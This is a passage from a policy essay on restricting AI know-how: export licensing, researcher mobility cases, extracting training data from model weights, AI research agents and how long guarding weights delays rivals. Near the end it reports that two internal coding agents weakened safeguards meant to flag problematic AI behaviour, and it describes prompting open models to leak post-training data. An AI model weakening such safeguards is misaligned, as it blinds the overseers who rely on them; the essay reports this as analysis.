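The printed-book method would help only with know-how. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,560 gigabytes, which would fill about a billion pages at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page. The code and settings for training a model might fit in a few volumes, which volunteers could scan as they did PGP's source code.

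The June order also applied to hosted models, which Anthropic could switch off within hours, whereas nobody could have switched off the copies of PGP already on people's computers. The order therefore cut off access to Fable and Mythos, whatever it achieved for security. For the same reason, the old disputes over publishing source code do little to settle whether the order was legal. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, similarly wrote in a post quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* that critics needed to move beyond the slogan "code is speech" and find cases showing that creating, distributing and using advanced AI are forms of protected expression.

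## Can the movement of researchers be restricted, and does it work?

Governments and employers can delay researchers who want to take their knowledge elsewhere, but they rarely stop them and often act after the knowledge has gone. The US government requires licences before foreign staff learn about controlled technology, but it refuses very few. It held one rocket scientist for five years, and he still went on to lead China's missile programme. Unlike locking up a file, restricting people can also drive them away. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from China and can leave if the country treats them as suspects. Short delays are the easiest restriction to justify, since a training method can lose much of its value within a year.

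### Licensing what foreign staff may learn

Under the deemed-export rule, an American employer may need a licence before it explains controlled technology to a foreign employee. Separate figures for these licences are scarce, but the ones that exist show very few refusals:

| Period | Applications counted | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | All deemed exports | About 900 a year | About 85% approved, under 1% refused |
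| 2020 | Release of technology to Chinese nationals | 482 | 3 refused |
| 2022 | All exports to China, including deemed exports | 5,064 | About 26% refused or returned |
| Fiscal year 2023 | All exports to all countries | 37,943 | 85% approved, 13% returned, 2% refused |

The oldest figures come from the Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), a review for the Commerce Secretary that counted 24 refusals in five years. The 2020 figures are from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). The 2022 figures are from *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023), testimony to Congress by the official then in charge of export licensing. The last row is from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*.

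A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the rule has no effect. According to Kendler, companies generally don't apply for licences they expect the government to refuse. An employer can also hire somebody else, or keep a foreign employee away from the controlled work, and neither decision appears in the statistics. Employers that do apply have to wait. In a US-China Business Council survey, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 35 per cent of companies cited delays in deemed-export licences. The average wait across all types of licence was 62 days in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*.

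The 2007 committee thought the rule had become "increasingly irrelevant", mainly because other countries could get most of the knowledge from someone else. Its chair, Norman Augustine, had run the defence company Lockheed Martin, so this was not a panel with an obvious bias against security. It also found several ways round the rule:

- An engineer who becomes an American citizen and then moves back to her native country is outside the rule.
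- A professor can teach controlled material to a class with foreign students in it, as long as the course is broadly available and in the university's catalogue.
- Knowledge of how to "use" a piece of equipment counted only if it covered operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Two people could learn three of these each and put their knowledge together.

Most of the export violations the committee knew about involved American citizens, whom the deemed-export rule doesn't cover. Only one case under that rule had ever gone to trial, partly because it is hard to prove what one person told another.

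The committee wanted the government to put "high walls" around a few technologies of real military importance and stop guarding the rest. That is sensible advice, but someone has to choose those technologies. When officials had earlier asked industry to propose a shorter control list, the combined answers came to more than 600 pages, because every company insisted that its own technology was critical. AI laboratories would probably answer the same way if a government asked them which training methods mattered. Twelve business groups doubted that the committee's plan was practical, according to the National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008). The licensing rule is still in force.

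The US government showed its own doubts about restricting researchers in October 2022. It restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China but left deemed exports out of the new licence requirement, so American companies did not need a licence under it to share the technology with Chinese employees in the United States. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), officials had decided that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that some Chinese employees would pass the technology on.

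The inspector general did not dispute that decision, but objected that nobody was managing the risk. BIS, the export-control agency, relied partly on companies to track what foreign staff could see, and had no programme to check whether the companies' systems worked. BIS replied that companies had every reason to protect their own secrets. That is true of secrets a company values, but the company doesn't suffer all the harm when its technology helps a foreign army.

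### Forbidding citizens to help

The October 2022 rules were much stricter for Americans. "US persons", who include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. A year later, BIS revised this part of the rules to stem what Kendler called "the flow of technical know-how".

Within days of the rule, American equipment makers pulled engineers out of Chinese plants. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The *Wall Street Journal* found at least 43 Americans among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Unless they could get a licence or move to work the rule didn't cover, they had to give up either their job or their legal status as Americans. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC,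 stayed, and the company's annual report in 2025 described him as a Chinese citizen.

The rule's effect on Chinese chipmaking is much harder to determine. BIS reported that China's main chipmakers scaled back their plans after October 2022, but the same package of rules cut off tools and components, so the loss of American staff may have contributed little. Kendler told Congress in December 2023 that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had removed its 14-nanometre process from the list of services on its website. SMIC was evidently disclosing less rather than losing capability, because by then Huawei had been selling a phone for more than three months with a processor that SMIC had made on a more advanced 7-nanometre process.

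### What employers can do through contracts and courts

Most people who move between AI companies stay in the same country, so the relevant law is employment law. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused since 1872 to enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from working for competitors. In a 1999 article, the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that this policy helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers spread what they knew when they changed jobs.

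In mid-2025, Meta hired several OpenAI researchers within a few weeks. One was Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became chief scientist of Meta's new AI laboratory. OpenAI could offer its staff more money to stay, but it couldn't make those who left wait a year before joining a competitor.

Employers in Britain can restrict researchers' movement. Long notice periods are common for senior staff, and an employer can put someone on "garden leave", which means paying them to stay at home until the notice runs out. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, also held some AI staff to non-compete clauses of up to a year, with pay. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind employees kept asking him how to get out of these terms.

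A year's leave probably protects a company's newest methods, since the researcher's knowledge is a year old by the time they join the next employer. There is no public measurement of how much protection it gives. The complaints suggest the leave could also backfire, because a researcher choosing between London and San Francisco may prefer the city where it is easier to leave an employer.

In California a company can still sue over trade secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. A federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. In September xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to obtain its trade secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it described what departing employees had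 done but no misconduct by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to amend it.

The two results fit the purpose of trade-secret law. Copied files leave records, and a court can act on them quickly. Proving that a new employer asked for or used a secret is much harder, especially if someone carried it in their memory. Trade-secret lawsuits are therefore least effective in the case that worries the RAND team, where an insight is small enough to share in a conversation.

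### Liang Mong-song and the late injunction

The best-known case of a court acting too late involves the chip engineer Liang Mong-song. He joined the Taiwanese company TSMC in 1992 and became one of its senior research managers. He resigned in February 2009 under an agreement not to work for a competitor for two years.

He then taught at a South Korean university with close links to Samsung, TSMC's competitor. In July 2011, a few months after the two years had ended, he officially joined Samsung. TSMC sued later that year, arguing that he was giving away its secrets and had started while he was teaching. In May 2014 a Taiwanese appeals court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, although his non-compete agreement had long expired. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the ban in August 2015.

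By then Samsung had what it needed to make 14-nanometre chips. It started selling phones with them in the spring of 2015, some months before TSMC's competing 16-nanometre process reached customers in volume, and it won part of Apple's order for that year's iPhone processor. TSMC's experts told the court that Samsung's processes had become increasingly similar to TSMC's. Liang can't have been the only cause, since Samsung had thousands of engineers and was spending heavily on the new process, but TSMC clearly thought he had made a large difference.

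In 2017 Liang moved again, to SMIC in China, as joint chief executive. SMIC was making 14-nanometre chips in volume by the end of 2019. In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, though he ultimately stayed, he wrote that his team had gone from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, which would normally have taken ten or more. He had reason to overstate his achievements, but the phone Huawei released in 2023 suggests that the 7-nanometre work was real.

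The Taiwanese courts were protecting particular secrets, and the ones Liang knew in 2009 would have been of little use to SMIC by 2017. SMIC hired someone who knew how to take a large team from one generation of chips to the next. No injunction could have stopped him from using that skill for long without ending his career.

In 2022, Taiwan made it a crime to pass certain key technologies to a foreign power, punishable by up to 12 years in prison. That may deter people from copying documents, but a manager with Liang's experience could still teach a great deal without using anything a court would recognise as a secret.

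### Keeping people in the country

China has gone further than Taiwan or the United States. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials worried that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive to gain leverage over China. Around the same time, the technology publication *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports.

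In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had barred two of the founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, from leaving China while the officials reviewed its sale to Meta. Manus had started in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta had agreed to buy it for about $2 billion.

These reports rest largely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether the limits have kept any knowledge in China. The limits can do little about methods that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish. Exit bans also work only on people who are still in the country, and founders who see what happened to Manus have a reason to leave earlier and to be more careful about going back for meetings.

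### Qian Xuesen's five years

The United States also once tried to restrict the movement of a single scientist, Qian Xuesen. He came from China to study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1935 and soon moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he had a security clearance and advised the US air force. In 1945 he went to Germany with an American mission to question captured rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

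In June 1950, the US government withdrew Qian Xuesen's security clearance because it believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. He could no longer do much of his work, so he decided to go back to China. Customs officers seized his luggage, including some 1,800 pounds of books and papers, and immigration officers held him for about two weeks on an island in Los Angeles harbour.

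One part of the government then ordered his deportation as a communist, while another refused to let him leave because he knew too much. Officials expected his knowledge to be out of date after a few years. For five years he lived under surveillance and could not leave Los Angeles County without permission. He kept teaching at Caltech, without access to secret work, and wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), an influential textbook on automatic control.

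In September 1955, after talks in Geneva in which China released captured American airmen, the United States let the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen leave for China. The next year he became head of China's first missile research institute. China launched its copy of a Soviet missile in 1960, a missile of its own design in 1964, a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and its first satellite in 1970.

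The delay did work in a narrow sense. Qian had seen no secret American research since 1950, so he could tell China nothing about the missiles the United States was building when he left. But China had no missile industry in 1955, and it needed someone who knew the underlying science, could train hundreds of young engineers and could tell ministers what to build first. His five years in California did not make him less able to do that work and may have made him more able, because he spent them becoming an expert in the theory of guidance and control.

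Qian was only partly responsible for China's missile programme. The Soviet Union supplied missiles, drawings and advisers until 1960, and China might have built missiles without him, though probably later. Dan Kimball, who had argued against letting Qian leave when he was a senior navy official, later called Qian's treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done. Qian's biographer Iris Chang found no good evidence that he had been a spy (*Thread of the Silkworm*, 1995).

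The decision that mattered most was the US government's revocation of Qian Xuesen's clearance in 1950, which made him want to leave even though he had applied for citizenship. Someone who favours restriction could argue that the mistake was to release him, but the government had no lawful way to hold him for life, and he would have been no use to American missile work while it refused him a clearance.

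### Paying scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its weapons scientists were left with little or no pay. Western governments feared that Iran, Libya or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which opened in 1994, and a similar centre followed in Kyiv. The two centres gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research, and tens of thousands of people took part over the years.

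Carrigan writes that the mass exodus to hostile states never happened. Many former Soviet scientists did emigrate, but to Western countries. The centres' re-employment programmes had progressed too slowly by 2007 to explain why so few went to hostile states. Carrigan thinks there was little demand for these scientists, because countries that build nuclear weapons rely on their own citizens.

There were some attempts to recruit weapons specialists. In late 1992 Russian officials stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. In 2011, four years after Carrigan's article, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. One person with the right experience can matter a great deal, so harm may have been done even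 without an exodus.

The grants may also have made scientists harder to tempt. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists for a 2005 article in the journal *International Security*. Roughly a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, but scientists who had received Western grants were less willing. People may respond differently to a real offer than to a survey, but a grant cost little compared with the harm it might have prevented.

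Carrigan's sharper criticism is that the governments worried so much about Russian scientists leaving that they paid little attention to foreigners coming in. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

This method is limited for AI because a government paying researchers to stay would have to bid against Meta, while the centres only had to outbid employers in a ruined economy.

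### Where the researchers come from

Restricting the movement of researchers harms a country more if it needs many of those affected. The think tank MacroPolo traced where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and worked, and defined the top tier as roughly the best 20 per cent. In 2022, 47 per cent of the top tier had taken their first degrees in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. In 2019, 59 per cent had worked in the United States and 11 per cent in China, so China was already keeping or attracting more of them.

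At American institutions, 38 per cent of the top-tier researchers had first degrees from China and 37 per cent from the United States. Shutting out everyone in the first group would therefore remove more than a third of these researchers. However, a first degree is only a rough proxy for nationality, and the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to the many people in this group who have since become citizens or permanent residents.

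Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American universities and companies in 2019. In 2025, after six years of worsening relations between the United States and China, 87 were still at American institutions.

DeepSeek's staff show how much a country can do with people who never studied or worked abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution examined the careers of more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Limits on foreign staff in American laboratories could have affected that quarter at most, and many of them had come as students and done the kind of open research that export rules exempt.

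Some of what the quarter learned may still have mattered, since one person can teach a whole team. But DeepSeek's record makes it hard to argue that Chinese laboratories depend on people coming from American ones.

### Do restrictions drive people away?

The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, comes closest to testing whether such restrictions work. It was meant to prosecute economic espionage, but many of its cases were against academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts, and several of these collapsed. *MIT Technology Review* built a database of the cases in 2021 and found that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage.

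In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues used the addresses on scientific papers to track when researchers of Chinese descent moved abroad. They found that departures from the United States rose by about 75 per cent after the Initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left went to China. In the team's survey of about 1,300 Chinese-American academics, 61 per cent had thought about leaving, and 45 per cent of those who had won federal grants now avoided applying for them.

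The Initiative can't explain all of this. The pandemic began in the middle of the period, Chinese universities were offering better jobs than before, and people who are afraid tend to be more likely to answer a survey about fear. Even so, the increase is large, and the reasons people gave fit the timing.

If 87 of 100 researchers remain after six years, about 2.3 per cent leave each year. If a harsh new policy raised that rate by 75 per cent, to about 4 per cent, 78 would remain after six years. The policy would have caused nine more people to leave, taking their know-how with them, in order to stop leaks by some of those who stayed. It could still be worthwhile if it prevented a few very damaging thefts, but the harm prevented would have to outweigh both the know-how lost through the nine departures and the research those people would have done in the United States.

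The figure of 75 per cent comes from all the sciences and from criminal prosecutions, so it may be too high for a milder measure such as staff vetting. AI researchers seem to react too. Yao Shunyu, who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that one large reason for leaving was Anthropic's public description of China as an adversarial nation. He moved to another American laboratory rather than to China.

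Non-compete clauses can have the same effect inside one country. Michigan started to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. Matt Marx, Lee Fleming and their colleagues used patents to follow inventors and found that the inventors changed employers about 8 per cent less often afterwards. But more inventors also left Michigan for states that did not enforce the clauses, and the most productive were especially likely to go.

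Companies can also move their research abroad. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee warned in 2007 that a firm with laboratories around the world could do this in response to American rules. The economist Britta Glennon later found a similar response when the United States tightened its limits on visas for skilled workers. Multinational companies hired more people at their offices in countries such as Canada, India and China.

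All this evidence concerns the people that restrictions push out. It can't show how many leaks the restrictions prevented, because leaks that never happened can't be counted. Whether the restrictions do more good than harm is therefore uncertain, but the known harm is to the same skills that a country wants to protect, and 38 per cent is a large share of them.

### What the law and fairness allow

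The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone may leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this right binding, though a state may limit it by law when that is necessary for national security. In 1999 the United Nations committee that oversees the covenant said a state can't stop someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. Qian's detention and a general ban on travel by AI engineers would both fail that test. The United States has ratified the covenant, but China, which signed it in 1998, has not.

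Another objection to rules based on nationality is that they classify people by passport. The 2007 committee thought current citizenship was a poor guide to loyalty and wanted officials to consider where someone was born, where they had lived and what they had done. That might exempt a British citizen who had left Iran as a baby, but it would also cover people the present rule does not, and officials would have to judge something as vague as a person's "probable loyalties".

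American law also forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship, so companies can be penalized either for breaking export rules or for complying with them in a discriminatory way. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its procedures for complying with export rules had unlawfully burdened immigrant workers.

Toner asked Congress for "a scalpel" that would let companies identify people who should not have access to the most sensitive secrets and monitor those who have it. She said state employment laws may discourage such vetting, and warned against broad measures aimed at immigrants. Individual vetting is fairer than a rule based on passports, and it would also cover Americans, who can steal secrets too. But someone must still decide what counts as a warning sign, and a careful security officer would notice if a researcher had family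 in China, which an innocent researcher cannot change.

A third problem for courts is separating a researcher's general skill, which belongs to the researcher, from trade secrets, which belong to the employer. An engineer may have learned, over several large training runs, when to wait out a jump in the error and when to go back to a saved copy of the model. Her sense of when a run is in trouble is probably a skill, while the exact alarm levels in her old employer's software are probably a secret. She may not be able to fully separate the two herself, and a judge will find it harder than she does.

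Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may restrict what someone does in a new job only on evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret, not merely because of what they know. California's courts take a similar approach. A company that can't point to copied files or a suspicious message will therefore find it difficult to stop a researcher from working for a competitor.

### The case for a short delay

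The best argument for restriction holds even if most of this is true. Restriction only has to keep know-how in until it has lost its value. The 2007 committee called technical knowledge "extremely perishable" and cited Intel, whose chairman had said that 90 per cent of the revenue from what it shipped on the last day of a year came from products that had not existed on the first. The committee used this to argue against restricting knowledge, but it also suggests that modest, brief restrictions might be enough.

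AI methods seem to age about as fast. In the earlier example of two rivals rebuilding a $1.5 billion model, the one with the complete recipe spent about $610 million less than the one who knew only standard methods. If both start a year later, when compute is cheaper and public methods are better, the saving falls to about $260 million, and after two years to about $180 million. A year's delay would therefore remove more than half of the recipe's value to a thief who wanted that particular model.

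A company could buy such a delay with paid leave. If all 50 people who knew the recipe resigned and each cost $1 million for the year (both figures are invented), the company would pay $50 million. That is a lot to pay people not to work, but much less than the recipe would have saved a competitor. Paid leave also avoids the worst legal and moral objections, since it doesn't depend on nationality and leaves people free to travel. A government could require such leave for a short list of secrets, and pay for it, but California would have to change its law or Congress would have to override it.

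This works less well against a leading competitor. Its researchers may be able to combine the secret method with what else they discovered during the year, in which case the method is still useful when it arrives. A finding about which experiments fail can also stay useful longer than the model it came from.

Delaying a researcher's move does not reduce their skill. Samsung waited two years for Liang and China waited five for Qian, and by then the secrets each man knew were dated, but he was still as able to build and lead a team.

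## If models can do AI research, do their weights contain the know-how?

A model's weights contain some know-how, and probably more with each generation. Researchers have recovered information about training data from the weights of small models, and a model may repeat material that its developer trained it on. Leading models can also do part of an AI researcher's job, so anyone who steals one gets some of the expertise needed to build the next, which makes weights more important to guard. But if openly available models can do the same research, rivals will rediscover secret methods sooner, and guarding either the weights or the methods will delay them less. Either way, rivals still need chips for experiments and training runs.

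### Recovering methods from the file

Weights can reveal some of the innovations used to produce them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. Researchers have also begun to find traces of the training data in the weights.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, studied what someone can learn from two copies of a model, one from before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and one from after. Their method has four steps:

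1. Subtract the old weights from the new ones, which gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model.
2. Collect a large amount of public text and have the fine-tuned model label each passage.
3. Calculate how training on each passage would move the old weights.
4. Pick passages one at a time so that their combined effect points in the direction found in step 1.

If u(x) is the adjustment that passage x would cause, and θ₀ and θ₁ are the old and new weights, the method looks for the set of passages that makes this total as large as possible:

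Σ u(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The result is a substitute for the original data. In one test, the team fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to sort news stories into four categories. Training on the real data gave 88 per cent accuracy, 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen by the method gave 80 per cent, and random passages gave 66 per cent. The substitute provided almost two-thirds of the real data's gain over random passages. On two other sorting tasks, it provided about 41 and 33 per cent of that gain.

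*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used a similar pair of files to estimate how much of the fine-tuning data came from each source. Its best estimates were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT, an older language model, and 10 for GPT-2.

A thief doesn't need this information to run a stolen model, but could use it to train another one without repeating the trials used to find a good data mixture. But both methods need the weights from before fine-tuning, which a thief may not have, and both teams tested fairly small models. The methods also don't recover the training code or a record of what failed. An expert with a leading model's weights would probably learn only a small part of the recipe this way.

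### Training a model on company secrets

An AI company could make a model more useful to its staff by training it on internal code, messages and experiment records. A thief who took the weights could then try to get the model to repeat that material.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that two open models repeated material from their post-training when prompted with the special markers that developers use to lay out a chat. Many of the outputs matched real training examples word for word or very nearly. The researchers could check this only because the developers had published the data. A thief would have no published data to check against, and would have to work out which outputs were real secrets and which the model had made up.

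Morris and colleagues point out that a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, while its fine-tuning data may take up less than one gigabyte. A model may not have room to memorise everything from pre-training, but it can easily memorise a smaller dataset. Secrets are therefore probably more exposed if a company uses them in post-training than in pre-training. None of these experiments involved trade secrets, so they can't show how often a model would reveal one.

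The company can avoid much of this risk by keeping internal material out of the training data and letting the model look it up when needed. An agent that reads the company's code during a task doesn't store that code in its weights. If the company does train a model on its secrets, it also has to keep that model away from customers, who might extract the secrets without stealing the weights.

### How much research can models do?

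Companies can leave their secrets out of a model, but they want it to be good at research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the progress of the company's coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

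Success varied widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time when they wrote the code that runs a finished model and serves its answers. Some of the skill of noticing that a run is in trouble, which had seemed a good example of tacit knowledge, now appears to be in the weights. Deciding what to do about the trouble is a separate task.

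OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to assign work that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. The agents also worked with OpenAI's tools and with experts who knew what to ask for. A thief would have the model without those tools and experts, and might get worse results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower skill under more controlled conditions: how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, apart from how well they write code. Each model or human expert described experiments in words, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out. Every model and expert had the same problem and scoring method, one Nvidia H100 chip, 40 hours of computing on it and 120 hours in total.

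The researchers kept the eight tasks secret but published an example they had decided not to use. In it, the participant has to select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts text well in all nine. Developers spend heavily on this kind of data preparation.

At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt. Their main measure was:

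compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a score ÷ compute the model needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it would take about 17 hours of computing to reach a result that took the best expert 40. Its average attempt cost $282, including the chip and the coding agent, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

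But Opus 5.5's final results were only 1.14 times as good as the best expert's, and final results have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. The model's main advantage was reaching a good answer quickly. The tasks also had clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, its multiplier on four tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

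The researchers also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas. Every component of those submissions appeared in the published literature, but the same was true of the experts' submissions. A short task with a fixed goal may be a poor way to test for original ideas.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, and experts often disagree about that choice. Anthropic asked AI safety researchers to compare pairs of research proposals and estimated that another researcher would agree with the resulting choices only 77 per cent of the time.

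Models that are good at parts of AI research don't necessarily speed up the whole. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

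Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different account the next month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The October measurements are stronger evidence than a remark in an interview. But steady progress doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, because progress might have slowed without it as improvements became harder to find.

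### A stolen model as a research assistant

A stolen method is of little use without good engineers, but a stolen model that can do research supplies some of their skill. It would be most useful to a group that can afford chips but can't recruit or manage a good research team.

In the earlier example of rebuilding a $1.5 billion model, the rival with only general knowledge needed $1,030 million, including $550 million for experiments. If a stolen model made those experiments 2.3 times as efficient, they would cost about $240 million. If staff costs fell in proportion to compute, the total would be about $610 million. The stolen model would therefore save the rival roughly $420 million, about 70 per cent of what the complete recipe would have saved.

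That estimate favors the thief, because it assumes that a result from experiments on one chip holds for a large project, and it leaves out the cost of running the model. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. The thief would still have to pay $100 million for the final training run, unless the model found a cheaper method.

A group with few chips would gain much less. If it had 100 chips for experiments, a multiplier of 2.3 would make them as useful as 230, but pre-training a leading model takes thousands.

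A rival can get Opus 5.5's help without stealing the model, because Anthropic sells access to it. But Anthropic can close a customer's account, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks. Neither obstacle would stop a thief who had the weights. The theft would matter most if the model were better at research than any on sale, as a company's unreleased models may be.

Guarding the weights would therefore also protect some know-how. It might eventually protect more, because a company whose agents do most of the research could tell fewer people about each method. The company would then need to monitor the agents too. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

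### Faster rediscovery

Open-weight models, whose weights nobody has to steal, are also getting better at research. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 0.45 on TasteVal, which means it needed roughly twice as much compute as the best expert. That is far below Opus 5.5's score, but Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.09.

Better research models should help rivals find secret methods for themselves. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes close to testing this. The researchers gave six language models the scientific literature up to 2025, asked them for research proposals, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the later research but fell far behind on concrete approaches, which are usually what a company would want to keep secret.

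If a rival's agents can test many approaches, they don't have to guess the right one the first time. Most of the better submissions in TasteVal combined published techniques in new ways. Agents may fairly easily find secrets of that kind by trial and error, such as a good data mixture or an unusual combination of known methods. A new idea as important as the transformer would probably be much harder to find.

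In Commey's model, faster rediscovery would reduce the value of guarding weights. In the earlier example, perfect security lengthened one group's average wait from 20 months to 120. If research agents doubled that group's yearly rate for rebuilding from 0.1 to 0.2, the same security would lengthen the wait from about 17 months to 60, so the added delay would fall from 100 months to about 43. But that group was short of chips, and agents might not double its rate if the shortage was what had held it back.

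Faster rediscovery would help a company racing the leader less than it would help someone who wants only a fixed capability. Suppose a rival normally takes two years to find a leader's methods, and agents then make both companies work twice as fast. The rival now needs only one year, but the leader finds as many new methods in that year as it used to find in two. The rival is one year behind instead of two, but no closer in capability. Someone who wants only a fixed capability gets it a year sooner.

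Agents could need less compute if they learned to predict experiments' results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed about half the gap between a baseline that repeats the previous score and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap by about 2030, and a rival could skip many experiments with predictable results.

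Some methods would still be hard to find without many chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale. A group that can run only small tests might therefore see little reason to adopt such a method. The group's AI agents could rediscover many small improvements and still miss the ones that matter most in large models.

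## How much time do weight controls buy, and against whom?

Guarding a model's weights delays a rival until it can rebuild the model or download an equally good one. Recent open-weight models have mostly matched the best publicly available closed models after two to seven months, though some tests suggest eight to ten months. The delay is most useful against criminals and smaller states, which may be able to run a stolen model but can't train their own. Against China, the delay is shorter and depends on better security than AI companies have. A few months can be enough to find thousands of software flaws, but fixes reach users slowly. Chip controls can lengthen the delay because every rebuild needs chips.

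### A simple model of the delay

Suppose that a thief could start using a stolen model immediately. If the developer prevents the theft, a rival with enough chips can still rebuild the model from whatever know-how has leaked, or work out the methods for itself. It will presumably choose the quicker way:

delay from guarding the weights = min(R, U)

Here R is the time the rival needs to rebuild with leaked know-how, and U is the time it needs to catch up unaided. R is normally shorter. But leaked know-how can also slow a rival down, as the stolen centrifuge design may have slowed Pakistan. A rival can ignore such a leak, so weight controls buy at most U.

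Say that R is four months and U is twelve. Both figures are invented.

| What the developer guards | Wait for a rival with enough chips to train | Wait for a rival that can only run models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None |
| Know-how only | None | None |
| Weights only | 4 months | Until someone else offers a comparable model |
| Weights and know-how | 12 months | Until someone else offers a comparable model |

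Guarding the know-how adds eight months in this example, but only if the weights are also secure, because a thief who has the weights doesn't need to retrain the model. The know-how could still help that thief build the next model, which this calculation leaves out.

A rival that can't train models can't use leaked know-how, so only guarding the weights delays it. The delay could last for years, or end much sooner if another company publishes a similar model. A rival that also can't get the chips to run the model gains nothing from the weights except the chance to sell them.

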